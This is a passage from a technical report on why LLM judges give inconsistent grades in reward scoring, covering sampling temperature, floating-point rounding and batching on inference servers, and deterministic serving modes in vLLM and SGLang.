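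The formula no longer holds when one call grades the whole rubric. The judge then writes all its verdicts in a single text, and each one depends on the reasoning and verdicts before it. If the reasoning begins by describing a reply as careless, criteria about accuracy, completeness and tone may all be more likely to fail. The variance then has an extra term for every pair of criteria:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_j w_j^2 \, p_j (1 - p_j) + 2 \sum_{j<k} w_j w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(c_j, c_k)$$

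The covariance is positive when two criteria tend to pass or fail together. If the two uncertain criteria in the example always did so, the standard deviation would rise from 0.07 to 0.10. For the ten criteria at 0.95, it would rise from 0.07 to 0.22, because one call in twenty would fail all of them. Negative covariance, which could arise if the judge tended to offset a fail on one criterion with a pass on another, would make the total vary less than it does with independent calls.

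You therefore can't tell how noisy the total is from agreement rates for individual criteria. Xie and colleagues' rubric judge graded all the items in one call, so the effect of its few changed verdicts on the reward depends on whether they changed one at a time or several at once.

### Experiments that changed the temperature

Yagubyan reran the pairwise comparisons at temperature zero. The average minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini, the verdict still changed between calls on seven of the 29 tasks, and one task had a minority share of 50%.

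Yagubyan made only ten calls per task at temperature zero, compared with 50 at temperature 1.0, and a small number of calls tends to understate the minority share. A judge that chose between two verdicts at random with equal probability would show an average minority share of about 38% over ten calls and 44% over 50. This difference is far too small to explain GPT-4o-mini's drop. Some of the remaining flips may again be order effects, which a lower temperature would not remove.

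Lowering the temperature reduces variance more for some judges than for others. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score a company chatbot's answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a few answers as fully accurate in some runs and completely inaccurate in others, but at 0 its scores hardly varied. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became more consistent at 0, while the consistency of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed.

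Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature zero than at 1, though this may be chance with so few runs. The result is still surprising because Haiku was by far the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's experiment, which also used temperature zero. Ayyagari asked it to choose between two answers, while Lau asked for a number and a written justification, which leaves more room for small differences, so a judge that is stable in one grading format may not be stable in another.

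Li and colleagues also checked whether temperature affected how often the judges agreed with people. These are their results on MT-Bench with the prompt that asked only for a verdict. In "separate scores", the judge rated each answer on its own, and the answer with the higher rating won.

| Judge and task | Pair disagreement at 0.01 | At 1.0 | At 3.0 | Agreement with humans at 0.01 | At 1.0 | At 3.0 |
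| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, comparison | 2% | 4% | 16% | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, separate scores | 5% | 13% | 24% | 54% | 54% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, comparison | 0% | 1% | 7% | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B, separate scores | 2% | 13% | 26% | 51% | 50% | 49% |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1.0 changed the judges' agreement with the human choices by no more than a percentage point, but increased disagreement between calls as much as sixfold. Even at 0.01, the judges disagreed with people on about 40% to 50% of items. Part of that gap may come from errors in the human labels and from counting a tie as a separate verdict, but sampling clearly accounts for very little of it. Very high temperatures did damage the replies. At 3.0, up to 49% of the verdicts Qwen gave with explanations were unreadable, depending on the task.

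In training, a judge needs to rank rollouts correctly even when temperature makes its scores vary. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tested this with a judge that scored sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter the user or agree with them regardless of the facts. The judge scored 30 responses, ten each from versions written to be strongly sycophantic, neutral or the opposite, five times at each temperature. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between a response's average score and its intended level stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

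This result offers limited reassurance for training because each response's score was an average of five calls and the levels of sycophancy were far apart. Some of the most sycophantic responses addressed the user as a supreme being. A policy's rollouts for one prompt are usually much closer in quality, so with a standard deviation of 1.0, scoring each rollout with a single call would often rank them in the wrong order.

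Some teams use a high temperature without choosing it. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code called the grading model without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on individual items near the pass mark reached about 50%. Training code that omits the temperature would have the same problem.

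Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when Tamba restricted the model to its single most likely token at each step. Because the seven were borderline, that share is a poor guide to how often ordinary items change. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) attributes such changes to small random differences in how the server runs the model, which can change a vote when the judge's scores for the two choices are nearly equal.

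### Fixed error at temperature zero

A judge that gives the same grade on every run can still be wrong. Suppose a judge answers with one token and gives a criterion a pass probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 1.0, the rollout would receive an average of 0.6 of the criterion's weight over many calls. At zero, the criterion passes every time, and nobody could tell from the grades that the judge was almost undecided.

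Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature on benchmark questions just to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of answering each one correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the variance between the questions' average scores is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, every chance above 1/2 becomes 1 and the rest become 0, which triples the variance to 1/4. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, lowering the temperature to 0 also shifts the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

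The objection is weaker when the judge makes only one call. In Miller's first example, a single sampled answer per question has a variance of 1/12 from the questions and 1/6 from sampling, for a total of 1/4, the same as at temperature zero. The difference is that at temperature zero, averaging repeated calls can no longer reduce the 1/6.

The same calculation works for one criterion. If the judge's average verdict is 0.6, one sampled verdict has a mean squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 relative to that average, while the constant pass given at temperature zero has an error of 0.4² = 0.16. Temperature zero is therefore closer with one call, but averaging two sampled verdicts reduces the error to 0.12, which is lower than the constant pass. For a criterion with an average of 0.9, rounding to a pass adds less error, so sampling needs ten calls to do better.

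Sampling errors partly cancel over a training run, even with one call per criterion, but fixed errors cancel only when every rollout in a group shares them. When they don't, temperature zero can understate or exaggerate the difference between rollouts. If the judge's probabilities of a pass are 0.6 for one rollout and 0.9 for another, both pass, and the policy gets no reward for the improvement. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, the scores differ by the criterion's full weight, even though the judge rates the rollouts almost equally. At a temperature of 1.0, the average differences would be 0.3 and 0.1 of the weight. This counts against temperature zero only if the judge's probabilities track quality. When a criterion is either met or unmet and the judge gives the right answer the higher probability, rounding 0.6 up to a pass removes mistakes.

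When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, temperature zero may not produce the verdict that sampling produces most often. Suppose 40% of sampled replies open with a complaint about a missing warning and end in a fail, while two other openings, at 30% each, lead to a pass. The criterion passes on 60% of sampled calls, but at temperature zero the server takes the likeliest opening and the criterion fails every time.

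In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) gave four open models coding, mathematics and reasoning problems, typically sampling 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. As the temperature fell towards zero, the success rate approached 100% on some questions and zero on the rest. The latter included a common type of easy question that the models usually got right with a small amount of randomness but reliably got wrong when they took the most likely token at every step.

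Orly and colleagues did not test judges, whose reasoning is often shorter than the solution to a coding problem, so the effect may be smaller in grading. Li and colleagues found a hint of it when they read individual replies from judges. At low temperatures, the judges tended to fix on one salient point and decide quickly, while at high temperatures they considered more aspects and wavered. Li and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over several high-temperature replies, but did not test this.

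The main argument for temperature zero is that people can check a repeatable grade more easily. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used zero for almost all of its tests to make the results as repeatable as possible. When a training log contains a surprising reward, a developer can rerun the call and expect the same verdict. If the verdict is wrong, one comparison with a human grader is enough to find the mistake, and the developer can reword the criterion and see whether the grade changes. If the verdict is sampled and has a pass rate of 0.6, a single rerun shows almost nothing about that rate, and even twenty calls would leave the estimate uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

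Saving every reply gives some of this benefit at any temperature, because a developer can still read the reasoning behind a logged reward. It doesn't show whether the judge would reach the same verdict again. Temperature zero seems the better choice for developing and debugging a rubric. For training, the choice is less clear and depends on how many calls the team can afford and how much the judge reasons before its verdict.

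### What providers allow

Users of some hosted models can no longer set the temperature to zero. Tamba reports that Anthropic has deprecated the temperature setting in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so people using these models as judges can't apply this usual remedy. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found that Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, rejected requests with a temperature of zero. The test code had to leave the setting out, so the model's answers varied by design. Because the weights are public, a team running Kimi on its own server could presumably still choose zero.

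A change of judge can also change the temperature. In Spörer's study, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the first sixteen models at temperature zero, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the last four. The prompt, decision rules and parser stayed the same, but Spörer gives no temperature for the newer judge. Regrading 100 answers with independent judges produced 89% to 94% agreement, and Spörer concludes that the grades do not depend on the judge's version. The check did not measure how often Opus 4.8 would repeat its own verdicts. A training run that upgraded its judge partway through could go from nearly repeatable rewards to sampled ones.

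Providers that accept a temperature of zero may still not guarantee identical results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic", and says that hosted services in general don't guarantee determinism.

Another control is the seed, the number from which the server's random number generator starts. With the same probabilities and the same seed, the generator makes the same draws, so a judge can repeat its replies even at a temperature of 1.0. Fixing the seed does not make the grade more accurate. If the judge's probability of passing a criterion is 0.6, a fixed seed would have a 40% chance of producing a fail, which would then repeat on every call. At temperature zero, a single-token verdict would be the more likely one, in this case a pass.

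Support for seeds is also shrinking. According to Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools, OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface still accepts a seed, but OpenAI has deprecated the option and describes it as best effort. The newer Responses interface has no seed option. The older interface also returns a "fingerprint" that identifies the server configuration, and if the fingerprint changes, the same seed may give a different reply. Dalerci and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's grades varied even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero.

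A seed could be more useful on a team's own server. If the judge answers with one token and the server uses the same seed for every rollout in a group, all the rollouts get the same random draw, which acts as a shared pass mark. Rollouts with equal pass probabilities then get the same verdict, and one with a higher probability never scores below one with a lower probability. Changing the seed between groups would vary the pass mark, so the average reward would still match the judge's probabilities. The benefit would mostly disappear for judges that reason before answering, because their replies diverge after a few words and the same draws no longer apply to the same choices.

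## Why grades vary at temperature zero

All the hosted judges that Ayyagari and Yagubyan tested changed some of their verdicts between calls at temperature zero, even though such calls should return the same reply. The likely reason is that rounding on the server makes the model's token scores differ slightly from call to call. This happens mainly because the server groups each request with whatever others have arrived at the same time. The difference usually has no effect, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the judge writes, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token.

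### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. With three significant digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the format has no room for the last digits of 1253.4. Every addition rounds in this way, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give an extreme case:

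$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. In $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$, the 0.1 is too small to register next to $10^{20}$, so the result is 0. In $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$, the two large numbers cancel first and the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all within about $10^{-16}$ of zero.

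Language models usually run on coarser numbers. The common format, BF16, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the older FP32 keeps about seven. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in both formats. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1.0 rounds the total up to 1.0078. Adding 1.0 and 0.0016 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1.0 again. The two totals differ by about 0.8%. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

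### Threads or batches

A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many cores. According to the usual explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their partial results in that order, so the rounding changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes as an example of a common view it considers incomplete.

The calculation that produces a model's reply doesn't need the GPU operation that adds results in whatever order the cores finish. Programmers can instead divide a sum into fixed pieces and combine them in a fixed order, with very little loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab checked this by multiplying the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and got exactly the same result every time. Thread timing can't explain the variation if a GPU gets the same answer each time it repeats the same work.

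The computation itself changes between calls. A server batches the requests it has in hand to use the GPU more efficiently, and the routines that do the arithmetic (called kernels) divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size.

One step in the model, for example, needs a separate sum for each row of the batch. With many rows, each core can take whole rows and add each from start to finish. With fewer rows than cores, a fast kernel avoids leaving cores idle by splitting each row's sum among several cores and adding the partial sums at the end. This groups the same numbers differently, so the rounding differs. Matrix multiplication has the same problem. GPUs also have special instructions for blocks of different sizes, each instruction may add in a different order, and the fastest choice depends on the batch.

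Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect of batch size by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other 2,047 rows should not mathematically affect the first row's result, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs made this error unusually large because the sums contained terms as large as a million that mostly cancelled. Running the script again on the same machine gave the same discrepancy.

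Batch size depends on how many requests the server has at that moment. The server would give the same replies if exactly the same set of requests arrived again in the same way, but users cannot control each other's requests. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that changes in batch size are the main reason nearly all model services vary at temperature zero, including those that run on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips. *Troubleshooting and Frequently Asked Questions*, from the open-source model-serving program SGLang, attributes roughly 95% of the variation to changing batches and the rest to caching.

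A training team that runs its own judge would have the same problem even with no other users. The training code typically sends grading calls for many rollouts together, and the batch shrinks as the last calls finish. The same rollout might be batched with sixty others on one call and with two on the next.

### How a small difference changes the text

Different rounding shifts the model's token scores, the logits, by tiny amounts. Whether this matters depends on how close the leading candidates are. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

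$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits. A small change $d$ in the gap between them changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)d$. If $d$ is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points, and one with a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They gave four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and ran each question 50 times alongside other random questions. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.2 and 0.8, as the formula predicts. The variation was similar across the four models, across three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

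Fu and colleagues infer that when one model's output is less stable than another's, the cause is probably more near-ties between candidate tokens, or longer replies, rather than more rounding noise. If the same is true of hosted models, the fortyfold range that Ayyagari found between judges on one platform could largely reflect how often each judge's top tokens are nearly tied. That is a guess, since nobody outside the platform can see how it runs each model.

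It isn't clear which batch sizes cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation as the batch grew from 2 to 16 on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues found more with batches of 8 than of 32 on two or four GPUs. A team therefore can't assume that small batches will make its judge more stable.

At temperature zero, a shift in token probabilities changes the text only if it reverses the order of the top two candidates. Yuan and colleagues show one such reversal. On one server configuration, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". On another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the reply differed from that word on.

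Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's output varies at temperature zero by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times. The 1,000-token replies included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would have matched word for word less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

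### Answers that change with load

The Feynman experiment doesn't show whether the differences affect anything a grader would care about. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only how busy the server was. SGLang, with its standard settings, answered the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, three times at temperature zero. The problems were sent 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, and then all at once.

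| Model | Problems whose text changed | Problems whose final answer changed | Accuracy in the three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

The counts include every problem whose answer changed at least once across the three runs, so any two runs disagreed, on average, on 1.7% to 2.5% of problems for Qwen and 0.8% to 1.2% for Llama. The changes mostly cancelled out in the total scores, as they did in earlier benchmark studies. Qwen's answers changed on 33 problems, but its score moved by only four.

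This is good evidence that load alone can change a model's conclusion, because Xin and colleagues kept the model, software, hardware and prompts the same. The rate probably doesn't carry over to judges, though. Both models solved about 94% of the problems, so most of the answers were in little doubt. A judge deciding whether an explanation is clear enough would have more close calls. On the other hand, the load on a training team's server might never vary this much.

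### Caching, experts and hardware

Prefix caching, like batch size, can change the order of addition. For each new token, a model computes weighted sums over all the tokens before it. The server stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens and, with prefix caching, reuses them when another request begins with the same text. (This is different from storing whole replies, as the platform in Ayyagari's experiment may have done.) Some kernels add the stored results separately from the new ones. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. If the server processes 128 tokens at once, they fill four blocks. If 80 come from the cache and 48 are new, the cached tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, so the sums are grouped differently.

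This probably affects judges often. All rollouts of a prompt share the grading instructions, question and rubric, so the server may process this opening from scratch for the first rollout and take it from the cache for the others. Regrading the first rollout later could then produce a different reply, even on an otherwise idle machine. Servers also split long prompts into chunks to fit them around other work, which can have the same effect.

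Large models have another source of variation because they run across several GPUs that must add up their partial results. Xin and colleagues found that the software chooses how to add them based on the amount of data in the batch. Some 8-bit number formats also set the rounding scale from the largest values in the whole batch, so the results depend on the content of other people's requests as well as their number.

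Mixture-of-experts models, which include both Qwen models described above, send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A small scoring network picks the experts with the highest scores. In principle, a rounding difference could swap two nearly tied experts, which would change the computation much more than the rounding itself. Xin and colleagues document a simpler dependence on the batch: the kernel that runs the experts takes its settings from a table according to the number of tokens in the batch. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, all 18 settings in the table gave exactly the same results, so this dependence caused no variation. Qwen's text changed more often than that of Llama, which has no experts, but a comparison of two models can't show that the experts were the reason.

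Different hardware also rounds differently. Kernels that give the same result for every batch size can still give different results on different types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). This could affect hosted judges, since providers often use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025).

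One of those faults was a TPU compiler bug that affected how the server selected tokens for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Another sent requests to the wrong servers, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault on only some servers looks like random variation to someone making repeated calls, but it can also lower the quality of the grades, which ordinary rounding doesn't tend to do.

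The number format matters more than any of the hardware differences that Yuan and colleagues tested. They ran a reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The replies diverged at some point on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32.

### Different text and different verdicts

A reward depends only on what the parser extracts, so two replies with different wording often earn the same grade. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would both satisfy a criterion that asks for Feynman's home city.

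Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had found the same gap in hosted models earlier. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. They also counted how often all ten replies to a question were identical, and how often all ten gave the same final answer. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with example questions in the prompt:

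| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Spotting a humorous edit of a name | 0% | 95.2% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |

Requiring all ten runs to match is a strict standard, and some of the disagreement may come from the answer-extraction code, which Atil and colleagues say relied on many hard-coded rules. Still, agreement varied widely between tasks. On the name-editing task, GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs, but it nearly always gave the same answer. On college mathematics, when the text differed, the answer often did too.

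Atil and colleagues also found that models were less consistent when they wrote longer replies. This makes sense, since every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of differing between two calls. The chance that the replies differ somewhere is then 0.1% for a one-token verdict, 10% for a 100-token explanation and 63% for 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Real near-ties fall at particular points, as in the Feynman experiment, so the true curve is less smooth. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, also warns customers that calls with a higher limit on reply length are generally less repeatable.

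Once two replies diverge, the chance that their verdicts differ depends on how consistently the judge's reasoning reaches the same conclusion. If 99% of the judge's possible lines of reasoning end in a pass, two diverged replies will disagree about 2% of the time, and only about 1% of all pairs of calls will disagree even with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The drug-risk criterion described earlier passes on 59% of sampled calls, so two diverged replies would disagree about 48% of the time, and about 30% of all pairs would disagree. These estimates assume that replies at temperature zero behave like sampled ones after they diverge, which is only roughly true.

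A judge that gives a one-token verdict with no reasoning is much less likely to change its grade between runs than one that reasons first. Its verdict changes only if the probabilities of pass and fail are so close that rounding alone can reverse their order, so a 59% pass probability would almost always produce a pass. The rerun of GPT-4.1 in *Behind Aggregate Scores* is consistent with this, since far fewer outcomes changed when the prompt asked for the verdict alone.

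Models trained to reason at length before they answer should therefore be the least stable judges. Yuan and colleagues compared two such models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with two ordinary models of about the same size. The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve configurations in BF16 at temperature zero. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

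| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) | Reply length on MATH500 (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 124 |

The often-quoted 9.2 amounts to fewer than three answers, because there were only 30 problems. The gap between the reasoning models and the others is much narrower on MATH500. Their reply lengths differ far more, partly because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens were often almost tied in the reasoning models, which would make each token more likely to change between runs, in addition to the risk from longer replies.

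These figures overstate how much a judge would vary on one stable server, because the configurations differed in hardware as well as batch size. They may be more accurate for a provider that spreads its traffic over many kinds of machine. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on grading, and reasoning for 300 tokens about one criterion is very different from writing thousands of tokens to solve a competition problem.

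### What is known about closed services

Batch size is a well-established cause of changed answers in open models. Scores change when researchers vary only the batch, and the variation disappears when they use kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. Atil and colleagues also got identical results every time when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual optimizations, although hosted versions of the same model varied.

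For closed models, the same explanation is an inference. Yagubyan calls rounding and batching the likely cause of the flips that remained at temperature zero, and Atil and colleagues say they can only speculate about hosted systems. They found that GPT-3.5 became more stable after they fine-tuned it, and they suppose this was because no other customers were sharing their private version, but fine-tuning could also have made the model more decisive.

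OpenAI tells developers that outputs will "mostly" match if the seed, settings and server fingerprint are the same. It attributes the remaining differences to the "inherent non-determinism" of its models but offers little explanation. It also says that it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Such a change could permanently shift a judge's borderline verdicts, causing drift as well as variance.

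Batching is still the best guess at what causes the variation in closed services. Providers with many customers have strong reasons to batch requests, and the arithmetic is the same. But different chips, faulty servers and unannounced updates would all cause similar variation, and someone who sees only the replies can't easily tell these causes apart.

### Rounding when the judge samples

Some judges can't run at temperature zero. GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Fu and colleagues expect rounding to matter for sampled text too, since it shifts the probabilities from which the server draws, but it probably has very little effect on run-to-run variance. If a judge answers with one token and passes a criterion with probability 0.6 on average, rounding might move this to 0.59 on one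 call and 0.61 on the next. Over many calls the criterion still passes 60% of the time, and two independent calls still disagree 48% of the time, the same as with exact arithmetic.

Rounding can change which token is sampled even when the seed is fixed. If a token's probability moves from 0.59 to 0.61, the same draw of 0.60 selects a different token. Yuan and colleagues' results with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 show this effect. They averaged Qwen2.5-7B's AIME score over 16 runs in each of six configurations. In FP32 the average was the same in all six, as one would expect if the seeds were fixed and the arithmetic almost exact. In BF16 the averages had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A team that relies on a seed to make a sampled judge repeatable therefore also needs the server's arithmetic to be repeatable.

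## Serving methods that return identical outputs

A server returns the same reply to the same request every time if other requests can't change the order in which it adds numbers. Since September 2025, engineers have found several ways to prevent such changes, all of which slow the server somewhat. These methods remove only the variation that comes from the server's arithmetic, so a grade that is identical on every run can still be wrong.

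### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. The other operations handle each number separately, so batch size doesn't affect them.

Normalization rescales the numbers that represent each token and needs one sum per token. The rewritten kernel always gives a whole sum to a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every batch size. That kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library in the lab's test, with the largest slowdowns on small batches. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested the same kernel on matrices the size of those in Llama-3.1-8B and found a peak speed 63% lower.

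Attention is harder to make reproducible because its sums run over all the earlier tokens. A server that generates one token at a time may have only a few very long sums to compute, so the kernel splits each one among several cores. Normally it chooses enough splits to keep the GPU busy, then divides the tokens evenly. With 1,000 tokens and four splits, each core adds up 250. If other requests already keep most of the cores busy, the kernel may use two splits of 500 instead, which changes the rounding.

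The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the splits and lets their number vary. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always become three splits of 256 and one of 232. If the kernel instead fixed the number of splits at four, the boundaries would depend on how much text the server processes at once. They would fall at 250, 500 and 750 when the server processes the 1,000th token alone, but at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 when it processes the same token as part of a 2,000-token prompt. With a fixed size, the boundaries for that token fall at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases.

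The new kernel puts cached and new tokens into one continuous sequence before it adds anything, so a cached opening no longer changes the grouping. Long prompts raise another problem, because the server may read only part of a prompt in one pass. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, illustrates this with two 6,000-token prompts. A server that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time would normally read the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. With a split size of 2,048, that would cut the second prompt's second split after 144 tokens. The deterministic mode reads only the second prompt's first 2,048 tokens and leaves the rest for the next pass.

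Thinking Machines Lab reran its Feynman prompt 1,000 times with the new kernels, and all the replies were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab requested 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with standard kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with standard kernels.

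### The modes built into vLLM and SGLang

The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang now both offer a deterministic mode, based on batch-invariant kernels, that teams can turn on with one setting at server startup. In LMSYS's tests of SGLang's first version of this mode, most workloads ran 25% to 45% slower. One test prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials with the standard settings and only one in the deterministic mode.

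In these modes, a fixed seed also lets a judge repeat a reply sampled at a temperature above zero. SGLang adds a random number, derived from the seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page, the deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. A team that wants to average several calls to its judge has to give each call a different seed, or every call will return the same reply.

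The modes don't cover every model equally well. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes its mode as beta and lists the models its developers have tested. The list includes gpt-oss-20b, which Xie and colleagues used as their rubric judge, and two of the five judges that Liu and colleagues compared, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested whether the vLLM and SGLang modes for identical outputs produced exactly the same logits when the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks, and the use of the cache varied. It also compared the logits for tokens generated one by one with those for the same tokens read as part of a prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. SGLang's mode also matched in every comparison with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated tokens and prompt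 tokens.

Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list, had mismatches in all four kinds of test with both programs. Its worst result was with vLLM's mode, which matched in none of the 90 comparisons that changed the prompt chunks. Different logits often lead to the same text, so these mismatches would change far fewer verdicts than their number suggests. A team should still test its own judge, ideally by sending the same grading prompts under light and heavy load and comparing both the token probabilities and the replies.

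Seeded replies can also change when requests share a server. Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch ran at temperature zero or used top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. The replies stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. A team that runs a judge and a policy on the same server could easily mix these settings.

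Qin and colleagues built their own engine, also called Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that neither scheduling nor caching can change a request's logits. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. The proof assumes that the compiler and a few other components work correctly, and the tests ran on a single GPU, which is too small for many of the larger judges.

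### Faster designs

The engines' modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel per operation for every batch. Four systems from 2026 keep most of the fast kernels. Three of them (LLM-42, CoRun and BlockLock) rely on position invariance, a weaker property that most standard kernels have. If the batch shape stays the same, a request gets the same result in any row, whatever the other rows contain. The server can therefore control the batch shape and leave most kernels unchanged.

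LLM-42 generates text in the normal way and then checks it. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, the server replays them in a pass that always has the same shape, padded with dummy tokens if needed. If the replay produces the same tokens, the server keeps them. Otherwise, it takes the replay's token at the first difference, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the replay, so that small differences don't carry over into later tokens.

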